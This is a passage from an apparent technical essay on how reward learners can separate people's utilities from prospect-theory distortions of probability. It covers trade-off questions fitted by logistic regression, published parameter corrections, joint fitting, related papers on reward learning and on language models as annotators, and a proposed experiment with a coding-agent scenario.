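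The comparison put the noisily rational model at a disadvantage because Kwon and colleagues supplied the rewards. If most people choose the option with the lower average reward, the model's closest possible prediction is an even split. A reward learner can instead change the rewards. For example, it can fit the majority's choice without any theory of risk by raising the value of the stable tower from 20 to 25 points, which makes people's caution part of the learned reward.

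The 1992 parameters would not have solved the problem here, because they give a 20% chance a weight of 0.26 and so predict that people will prefer the unstable tower. Kwon and colleagues instead fitted the parameters to the participants' choices. Those choices may have differed from the 1992 prediction because the online participants inferred the risk from videos, in which one of five unstable towers stayed up.

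### A simulated robot among pedestrians

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect on learned rewards most directly, using a simulation. A robot moved among simulated pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. In each scene it could take one of seven actions, such as stopping, slowing down or turning left. Because the pedestrians' behaviour varied, Tung and colleagues ran each action 50 times. They scored every run on five features: the robot's progress, the smoothness of its path, its distance from pedestrians, how far it made them deviate, and the number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features, with the largest weights on progress (0.30) and collisions (−0.25).

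Three synthetic "teachers" then compared pairs of actions. One followed expected utility, another followed prospect theory with the 1992 parameter values, and the third had stronger distortions, including a λ of 3. Each teacher's choices contained Bradley–Terry noise. Tung and colleagues trained two learners on the comparisons. One assumed expected utility and estimated only the feature weights, while the other also estimated the prospect-theory parameters.

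The learners were scored on their regret in new scenes, which is the difference in value between the action the teacher would choose and the action the learner selects. With the two prospect-theory teachers, the learner that fitted prospect theory had substantially lower regret, and its regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. With the expected-utility teacher, the expected-utility learner had lower regret, because the extra parameters in prospect theory made learning less efficient.

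No human took part, and the successful learner used the same family of models that had generated the choices. The experiment therefore shows what a learner gains from having the right model, but not whether prospect theory is the right model of people who supervise robots. The teacher with the 1992 values also did not quite match the typical person described in 1992, because Tung and colleagues put those values into a different weighting formula, Drazen Prelec's. If the worst of 50 runs is a loss, its weight is about 0.08 under Prelec's formula and 0.06 under the original, compared with a true probability of 0.02.

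Tung and colleagues measure regret using action values defined by the teacher's own model, so a learner with low regret acts as the distorted teacher would. The 2001 corrections are instead meant to recover the underlying utilities. Tung and colleagues do not report how close the learned feature weights came to the true ones, so their results do not show how well the learner would recover those utilities.

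The earlier paper *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured more directly what a learner believes about the reward. It simulated people with various biases in small decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. When the learner treated a biased person as noisily rational, its beliefs could end up less accurate than if it had ignored her behaviour. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, which gives some hope that correcting for bias with average parameters would help. However, the paper's version of prospect theory distorted only the rewards, not the probabilities.

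### Why more choices may not help

Even a learner with the right theory needs choices that can separate the reward from the distortion of probabilities. Suppose every lottery has only one non-zero outcome, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. If $0 is the reference point and has a utility of 0, the value of the lottery is w(p)·u(x), where w is the probability weighting and u is the utility. Squaring both w and u squares every value but leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged. *Compound Invariance Implies Prospect Theory for Simple Prospects* (Bleichrodt, Kothiyal and colleagues, 2013) shows that choices between such lotteries determine w and u only up to a common power, apart from the units of measurement.

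The table gives the sure amounts that two people find as good as each lottery. Anna follows expected utility and values every dollar equally. Beth underweights probabilities, but each extra dollar is worth more to her than the last.

| Lottery | Anna: w(p) = p, u(x) = x | Beth: w(p) = p², u(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $10 | $10 |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $50 | $50 |
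| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | $75 | $66 |

Only the last question distinguishes Anna from Beth. The difference matters when advising them, because a sure $60 has a higher expected utility than an even chance of $100 under Anna's utilities, but a lower one under Beth's.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. Even with unlimited data, a learner may settle on any member of the group that contains the true reward. This does no harm if every member leads to the same decision, but Anna's and Beth's utilities lead to different ones.

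The problem also limits an encouraging result. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that decisions made under uncertainty can reveal preferences that can't be learned from decisions made under certainty. Its main example is a doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the diagnosis is always certain, every sensible doctor treats the sick patients and sends the others home, so an observer learns nothing about how bad a doctor considers each kind of mistake. Under uncertainty, a doctor who follows expected utility treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, where a needless treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. When the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The method can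 also work for a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, if she makes the best use of the rest.

But the result assumes expected utility, and Laidlaw and Russell leave prospect theory to future work. Suppose a missed heart attack is nine times as bad to the doctor as a needless treatment, so that c should be 0.10. If she has the 1992 weighting function for losses, she treats a patient with probability q of a heart attack when

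9·w−(q) ≥ w−(1 − q).

The two weights have the same denominator, so this simplifies to

[q/(1 − q)]^0.69 ≥ 1/9,

which holds when q is at least 4%. The learner records c = 0.04, as if a missed heart attack were 24 times as bad as a needless treatment. More decisions of this kind can never reveal the error, because an undistorted doctor with a threshold of 0.04 would treat exactly the same patients.

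### What can separate reward from distortion

The learner can sometimes tell Anna and Beth apart if it assumes a model of how they make mistakes. In the Bradley–Terry model, the rate of mistakes depends on the difference in value between the two options. Anna would confuse $40 with $50 as often as $90 with $100, because both differences are 10. Beth's differences are 900 and 1,900, so she would make fewer mistakes with the larger amounts. But if mistakes depended on the ratio of the two values, squaring every value would have the same effect as making the person more careful, and the learner could no longer tell Anna from Beth.

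Fixing a formula for the weighting function has a similar effect. Squaring Prelec's one-parameter function gives a function outside that family, so a learner restricted to the family will reject the squared version regardless of the evidence from the choices.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which fits prospect theory to the risky choices of language models, notes that its loss-aversion parameter, λ, cannot be separated from its noise parameter when all outcomes are losses. In that case λ multiplies every value, so strong loss aversion looks the same as unusually consistent choice. Pooling choices across people adds another problem. According to *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020), which studies lotteries over three prizes, choice frequencies identify the mix of preferences in a population if everyone follows expected utility, but generally not otherwise.

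Observing people in more varied situations is a safer remedy than making an assumption about their mistakes. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) study learners that watch people act instead of asking them to compare options. Most such learners assume that people are neutral towards risk, but Lazzati and Metelli let the learner infer a utility function for the total reward. They find that behaviour in one environment only partly determines this function, and that watching the same person in several environments reduces the ambiguity. Their model does not include probability weighting, which would add another unknown. A learner that can choose its own questions has other options, such as the trade-off method.

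### Prospect theory as a training objective

Other machine-learning methods use prospect theory without trying to recover anyone's utilities. The best known is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced for training language models. It needs only responses labelled desirable or undesirable. The outcome of a response is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model is, and this takes the place of a sum of money in prospect theory. KTO compares this number with a reference point and weights desirable and undesirable responses separately.

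KTO performed as well as or better than a leading method based on pairwise comparisons, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But this is not evidence about how raters make decisions, because engineers choose the multipliers instead of measuring anyone's loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues also replaced the 1992 value function with a smoother curve because the original made training unstable. They left out probability weighting, arguing that people never see the full range of responses a model could give.

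Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, restore probability weighting. They assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs as they do those of money lotteries, and they adjust training to imitate this. With the adjustment, training on a fixed set of responses worked as well as the slower method of generating new ones throughout training. In mathematics, it let them collect new training data up to 64 times less often without a loss in performance. A computer can check the answers to such problems, so human perception of probability hardly seems relevant. The adjustment is therefore more likely to help by making training more stable than by matching human psychology.

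Researchers have also built agents that maximize a prospect-theory value instead of the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) does this so that an agent avoiding obstacles behaves more like a human. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) develops a more general training method, which takes the utility and weighting functions as given.

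Lepel and Barakat show that an agent that weights probabilities as in prospect theory may have to randomize to follow its best strategy. Suppose an agent values money linearly and gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% weights of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.95. A sure $50 is worth 50 to it, and an even chance of $100 is worth 55. If it takes the gamble 20% of the time and the sure $50 otherwise, it has a 10% chance of $100 and an 80% chance of $50, so a 90% chance of at least $50. This mixture is worth 0.5 × 100 + (0.95 − 0.5) × 50 = 72.5, more than either option alone. An agent that maximizes expected reward never gains from randomizing in this way.

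Such an objective is useful for simulating people or predicting what they will do, as in the cup-stacking task, but it is harder to justify for a system that gives advice. Lepel and Barakat describe an agent that helps a doctor treat chronic pain. It would recommend opioids if the pain were far above the patient's reference point, and move away from them as the risk of dependency grew, partly because it overweights rare catastrophes. The 2001 corrections are meant to keep the reference point and the overweighting out of the recommendation.

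## Could a reward learner use the trade-off method or the corrections?

An engineer who wants to learn what people value, apart from how they distort risk, could ask trade-off questions, in which the event's weight cancels out. Ordinary questions could also work if the learner's model of choice includes the distortion. The engineer could set the distortion using published average parameters, or have the learner estimate it along with the reward, as Tung and colleagues did in simulation.

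No published reward learner has used the trade-off method, but a short derivation shows that it fits the Bradley–Terry model well. The derivation combines the two models and is not a published result.

### Trade-off questions as a regression

Wakker and Deneffe's method needs an outcome that makes two lotteries equally good. A reward learner usually gets only a series of choices from an annotator (a person who compares options to produce training data), and some of those choices are mistakes.

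Suppose the annotator chooses between (X, A; r) and (x, A; R). The event A and the gauge outcomes r and R stay the same in every question, and X and x are both better than R. If she gives A the weight s, the first option is better by

s·[u(X) − u(x)] − (1 − s)·[u(R) − u(r)].

The last term is the same in every question, so call it c. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that she chooses the first option is

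σ(β[s(u(X) − u(x)) − c]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β measures how consistently she chooses. Multiplying out the bracket gives βs·[u(X) − u(x)] − βc, which is a straight line with slope βs and intercept −βc.

Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no data, fits this kind of line. The learner represents u as a weighted sum of simple curves and uses the differences between their values at X and x as inputs. Every estimated coefficient contains the factor βs, which only sets the arbitrary unit of the utility scale, so the learner needs neither s nor the probability of A.

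The gauge outcomes also make the result less dependent on the assumed pattern of mistakes. If the annotator chooses each option half the time, then s·[u(X) − u(x)] = c, whatever β is, so two steps that both produce an even split are equal in utility. When the annotator compares sure outcomes, an even split shows only that the two outcomes have equal utility.

### A coding agent

Suppose a coding agent has two plans for moving a company's software to a new library. The hours of work each plan saves depend on whether the library's supplier releases an update this month, and nobody knows how likely that is. Without the update, plan 1 always saves one hour and plan 2 always saves four. The engineer varies only the hours saved if the update comes.

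Let the annotator's true utility for h hours be √h, her weight for the update 0.42 and her β 5. Then c = 0.58·(2 − 1) = 0.58, and the expression inside σ is 2.1·(√X − √x) − 2.9. The table shows how often she and a second annotator, whose weight is 0.5, would choose plan 1.

| Hours saved with the update, plan 1 against plan 2 | True utility gained | Plan 1 chosen, weight 0.42 | Plan 1 chosen, weight 0.5 |
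|---|---|---|---|
| 16 against 9 | 1 | 31% | 50% |
| 25 against 16 | 1 | 31% | 50% |
| 36 against 25 | 1 | 31% | 50% |
| 25 against 9 | 2 | 79% | 92% |
| 36 against 9 | 3 | 97% | 99% |

The learner's only data are the choices. Because the first three rates are the same, it infers that the steps from 9 to 16, 16 to 25 and 25 to 36 hours are equally valuable. If 9 hours has a utility of 0 and 36 hours a utility of 1, then 16 hours has a utility of 1/3 and 25 hours 2/3. The learner correctly infers these utilities for both annotators.

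Ordinary questions would mislead a reward learner. The first annotator finds an even chance of 36 or 9 hours as good as a sure 18, because 3 + 0.42·3 = 4.26 and 4.26² is about 18. A learner that assumes expected utility gives those 18 hours a utility of 0.5, but the true utility is 0.42. If the agent later chooses between a sure 19 hours and an even chance of 36 or 9, it will take the sure option. With the trade-off utilities, 19 hours has a utility of 0.44, less than the gamble's 0.5, so the agent would correctly take the gamble.

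The benefit comes more from the design of the questions than from any theory of weighting. A learner that wrongly fixed the weight at 0.5 would still space the sequence correctly if it treated the value of the gauge outcomes as unknown. Its only error would be to overestimate the gap between one and four hours by 38%. But if a single formula for u had to cover the gauge outcomes too, that error would spread to the rest of the curve.

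### How many answers a step takes

A computer can search for the point of indifference by repeatedly halving a range of values. With 64 possible values, the search takes six choices if every answer is right. But one early mistake permanently confines the search to the wrong half of the range, and answers close to indifference are little better than random.

Regression can handle mistaken answers but needs far more answers. In the coding example, if the slope is already known, the learner needs about 800 answers to each question to show with 95% confidence that two steps are equal to within 10%. For a margin of 25%, it needs about 130. If the utility curve were smooth, the learner would need fewer answers because each one would help to locate the whole curve.

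In return, the engineer can fix all the amounts before the first question. No answer is used in a later question, so errors do not build up and paid annotators have no reason to exaggerate.

The fit assumes that β is the same for small and large amounts. If the first annotator were half as consistent when comparing 36 hours with 25, she would choose plan 1 in 40% of her answers instead of 31%, and the learner would estimate the step to be about a fifth larger than it is. If she chose each plan half the time, halving β would not change her choice rates. The engineer should pick gauge outcomes that keep most answers near 50%, where each answer is also most informative.

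Choosing the questions adaptively could also reduce the number of answers needed. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that selects the comparison expected to reveal most about the aspects of the reward that matter, such as how it ranks possible behaviours. Annotators in the paper compare finished behaviours, not lotteries, but the method accepts any model of how people respond, including the one above. It suits trade-off questions because it can ignore parameters that do not affect the result, such as β and s, which the agent never uses. A learner that tried to estimate every parameter would use some of its questions on these two.

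### Annotators differ

Companies usually pool answers from many annotators, which can bring the bias back. Suppose the annotator with a weight of 0.5 compares 16 hours with 9, and the one with 0.42 compares 25 with 16. The choice rates are 50% and 31%. A learner that fits one line to both will estimate that the second step is smaller by about a third of a step, even though the two annotators have the same utilities.

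If both annotators answer every question, the error almost disappears. The average choice rates for gains of one, two and three steps are then 40%, 86% and 98%, which still fit a single logistic curve closely. The fit would not be close with weights as far apart as 0.3 and 0.7. It is safer to give each annotator her own slope and intercept, and to pull these towards the group average when her data are sparse.

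An annotator who ignores the stated probability does no harm if she gives the event the same weight every time. Annotators who look only at the best possible outcome, or only at the worst, are more of a problem. The first kind will nearly always choose plan 1 and the second will always choose plan 2, so neither reveals much about the spacing of the amounts in between.

Some people probably do use such rules. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) asked people to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. The words "highest" and "chance" appeared five times as often in these instructions as in those an AI wrote based on the same people's choices, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in the AI's instructions.

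Even an attentive annotator may react differently to a written description of a risk than to the risk itself, a difference known as the description–experience gap. Laidlaw and Russell cite this gap as a reason to observe people's real decisions instead of questioning them. The trade-off method gives up the advantage of observing real decisions because it needs a fixed event and fixed gauge outcomes, which real decisions rarely have.

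### Losses and text

A coding agent can also waste hours, for example by introducing a bug. The learner then needs separate questions about losses, plus linking questions like those of Abdellaoui and his colleagues to put the utility curves for gains and losses on one scale. Even a sequence of savings can cross the reference point, because an annotator who expects the agent to save 20 hours may see a saving of 9 hours as a loss.

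The original method would fail for chatbot responses because an engineer can't improve them by small, controlled amounts, but the regression can estimate a separate utility for each response on a fixed list. Two clearly bad responses could serve as gauge outcomes. For example, an annotator would choose between two coin flips. The first gives response 1 on heads and the worse of the bad responses on tails, and the second gives response 2 on heads and the better one on tails.

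Using the trade-off method in reward learning is possible but unattractive. The person comparing responses has to read four instead of two and imagine a coin toss unrelated to her task. With a short list, few pairs will give an even split, so the spacing again depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes. The usual comparison of two finished responses involves no probability weighting to remove. The method makes more sense for agents whose actions have uncertain results that people can count, such as hours, money or errors.

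### Published averages and joint fitting

Correcting with published parameters takes the least work. The engineer replaces each stated probability with its weight, multiplies losses by λ, and estimates only the utilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's weight of 0.42 for an even chance, the learner would assign the correct utility to the annotator's sure 18 hours. But someone who does not distort probabilities would name about 20 hours, and the learner would assign that outcome a utility of 0.42 instead of the correct 0.5.

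This correction also requires a known probability, and in the software update example nobody knows it. The correction may help least when an agent is choosing between two risky options, which is when the agent most needs it. Bleichrodt and colleagues found that prospect theory did not improve on expected utility when both options were risky, and most plans for a robot or coding agent are risky.

Joint fitting estimates the distortion from the data, but only within the formulas the engineer has chosen. Stott (2006) fitted 256 versions of prospect theory, each combining a formula for utility, one for probability weighting and one for random choice. The best combination was a power function for utility, Prelec's weighting function and the logistic rule that Bradley–Terry also uses. The best choice for each formula depended on the others, so an engineer who picks the wrong formula for random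 choice may also get the wrong utilities.

Fitting a model with more parameters also takes more answers. Ellis and Huang's 267 participants each made 13 choices between two lotteries, and an expected-utility model fitted to each person's choices then predicted 75% of that person's later ones. Cumulative prospect theory did about as well, although many participants had violated expected utility. Thirteen choices may be too few for the extra parameters to improve the predictions.

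| Route | What it needs | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off questions | New questions with a fixed event and gauge outcomes; many answers per step | Each annotator's weight stays constant; amounts keep their rank and sign | Existing data; most text responses; pooled annotators with different weights |
| Published averages | Stated probabilities and a known reference point | Annotators resemble the people in the original studies | Unusual annotators; unknown probabilities; perhaps choices between two risky options |
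| Joint fitting | Varied lotteries and many answers | The formulas for utility, weighting and mistakes are right | Small or uniform data sets; wrong formulas |

An engineer can combine the first and last routes by using trade-off questions to determine the utilities, then a few questions with stated probabilities to measure the weights. The learner still fits everything together, but the utilities no longer depend on the weighting formula being right. Published averages are most useful as a check on old data. If applying them changes the agent's decision, the data cannot settle that decision.

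### Attempts so far

The closest attempts come from decision-support systems, which help a user choose and are older than today's reward learners. These systems have often used the standard gamble, as *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) does.

In *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, Hines and Larson (2010) simulated users with the 1992 parameters and had a system ask them standard-gamble questions until it could supposedly guarantee a nearly optimal recommendation. In almost a third of cases, the recommendation was worse than the guarantee allowed.

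Their replacement was inspired by the trade-off method. The system first finds a probability p* whose weight is half the weight of 1 − p*. With the 1992 weighting function, p* is about 24%. It then asks what prize at a 76% chance is as good as a given prize at a 24% chance, when both gambles otherwise give the same worse outcome. The utility of that prize must be halfway between the utilities of the worse outcome and the given prize. Unlike a standard sequence, this lets the system choose which part of the utility curve to examine next. Finding p* took about 14 questions on average, after which the system asked up to 20 more. All the users were simulated, and Hines and Larson doubted that real people could answer the questions for finding p* precisely enough.

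Perny, Viappiani and Boukhatem (2016), in *Incremental Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Under Risk*, used the trade-off method. To measure utility between 0 and 1,000, they placed the gauge outcomes above the range, at 1,050 and 1,600, and drew a smooth curve through the resulting sequence. The curve was almost identical to one from a different method that also allows for probability weighting. But their simulated user stated exact indifferences and never made a mistake, and a reward learner can't count on either. Their system also keeps the user's probability weights when it recommends a lottery, as Buchak would want.

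Only some newer work has moved in this direction. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) asks people to choose between a lottery and a sure outcome, the format in which the certainty effect is strongest, and interprets every answer using expected utility. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) also assumes expected utility. By contrast, *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) bases its measure of financial risk on cumulative prospect theory and discusses Abdellaoui's use of standard sequences.

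*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers using price lists to learn users' attitudes to risk. A user works down a list of paired bets, and the row where she switches to the riskier bet shows how cautious she is. That row is useful for an agent meant to copy her caution, but it cannot support a correction because it does not show whether the caution comes from her utilities or from her probability weights.

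### Language models as annotators

Developers also use language models in place of human annotators, and the models may not share human distortions. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that prospect theory best described the lottery choices of eight out of nine models, but their loss aversion was weak, with λ between 0.88 and 1.59. The models did treat losses and gains differently when they rated outcomes one at a time, so a reward learned from ratings could contain a bias that a reward learned from choices would not. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that the theory fits larger models better but does not fit every model, and that some models are more sensitive to gains than to losses.

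Correcting a model's answers with human averages could therefore produce large errors. Suppose a model has a λ of 1.1, does not distort probabilities, and answers 70% to a standard gamble. The correct utility is 0.68, but correcting for a human λ of 2.25 gives 0.51.

Trade-off questions would not need a value for λ, and they could require far fewer answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a model with public weights computes a score for each possible answer before it picks one. The difference between the scores for "plan 1" and "plan 2" directly gives the logarithm of the odds of choosing plan 1 over plan 2. One reading of the scores could replace the 800 answers that a step might take with a human.

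All 12 models they tested were averse to risk and ranked investments consistently, but the strength of a preference was less stable than its direction. Moving an option to another position or adding a clearly worse third option could change the score. The regression depends on the strength of preferences, so an engineer would have to ask each question in both orders and check that the spacing stays the same. Keeping the scenario's wording fixed would also be sensible, since *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) suggests that wording affects how models respond to risk.

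Consistent answers would not be enough for a reward learner. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94% of further choices, but it also reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. Buchanan and Foster could train a model to have almost any attitude to risk they chose. A reward learned from such a model's choices may reflect the attitude its developer picked, and removing probability weighting would not turn that reward into a human preference.

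### An experiment with people

These methods are hard to test on people because nobody knows their true utilities. One solution is to teach participants a utility function. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants learned the reward for each object and type of terrain in a delivery game, and practised controlling the agent, before they compared its routes.

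An experimenter could do the same with the coding agent. The experimenter would tell about 300 participants that h saved hours earn a bonus of $10·√h, so 9 hours are worth $30 and 36 hours are worth $60. One in ten would receive a bonus, based on a question the experimenter selects before the session. Over such a small range, each extra dollar should be worth nearly the same, so the correct utility of the hours is known and the same for everyone.

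Each participant would answer 18 trade-off questions with the amounts from the table above, and choose 18 times between a sure number of hours and an even chance of 36 or 9 hours. Asking about each single step three times would give 900 answers per step, about as many as the earlier calculation requires. Half the participants would know that the event in the trade-off questions has an even chance, and the others would know only that it stays the same.

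Four learners would then receive 18 answers per person:

- One assumes expected utility and uses the choices with a sure option.
- One uses the same choices but applies the 1992 parameters.
- One fits the trade-off regression, with a separate slope and intercept for each person.
- One estimates utility and weighting together from nine answers of each kind, using only participants who knew the probability.

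The main measure should be the distance between the learned curve and the curve that participants were taught. A second measure would be the bonus money lost when an agent uses the learned utilities to choose between new plans. If people give an even chance a weight of 0.42, the expected-utility learner should place the halfway point near 18 hours instead of the correct 20. If they give it a weight of 0.5, that learner should do at least as well as the others, and the more complicated trade-off questions would not be worth asking.

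Accuracy in predicting participants' next choices would be a poor main measure, because a learner that removes their distortions should predict their risky choices worse. Asking participants which agent they prefer would not help much either. When Ellis and Huang let people choose between two agents, only 56% of those for whom one agent was more accurate picked the more accurate one.

Another block of questions could place a gauge outcome inside the range of hours. Equal steps should then produce different choice rates if weights depend on rank, and the same rates if Bernheim and Sprenger are right that rank does not matter. In the second case, engineers could drop the requirement that gauge outcomes stay outside the range, which is one of the method's most awkward restrictions.

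Teaching participants a bonus table leaves out the uncertainty people have about their own values. In a follow-up, the experimenter would therefore ask professional programmers about hours of their own work, with no bonus table. The experimenter would have no correct curve to compare the answers with, but could repeat the questions with different gauge outcomes and check whether the spacing stays the same.
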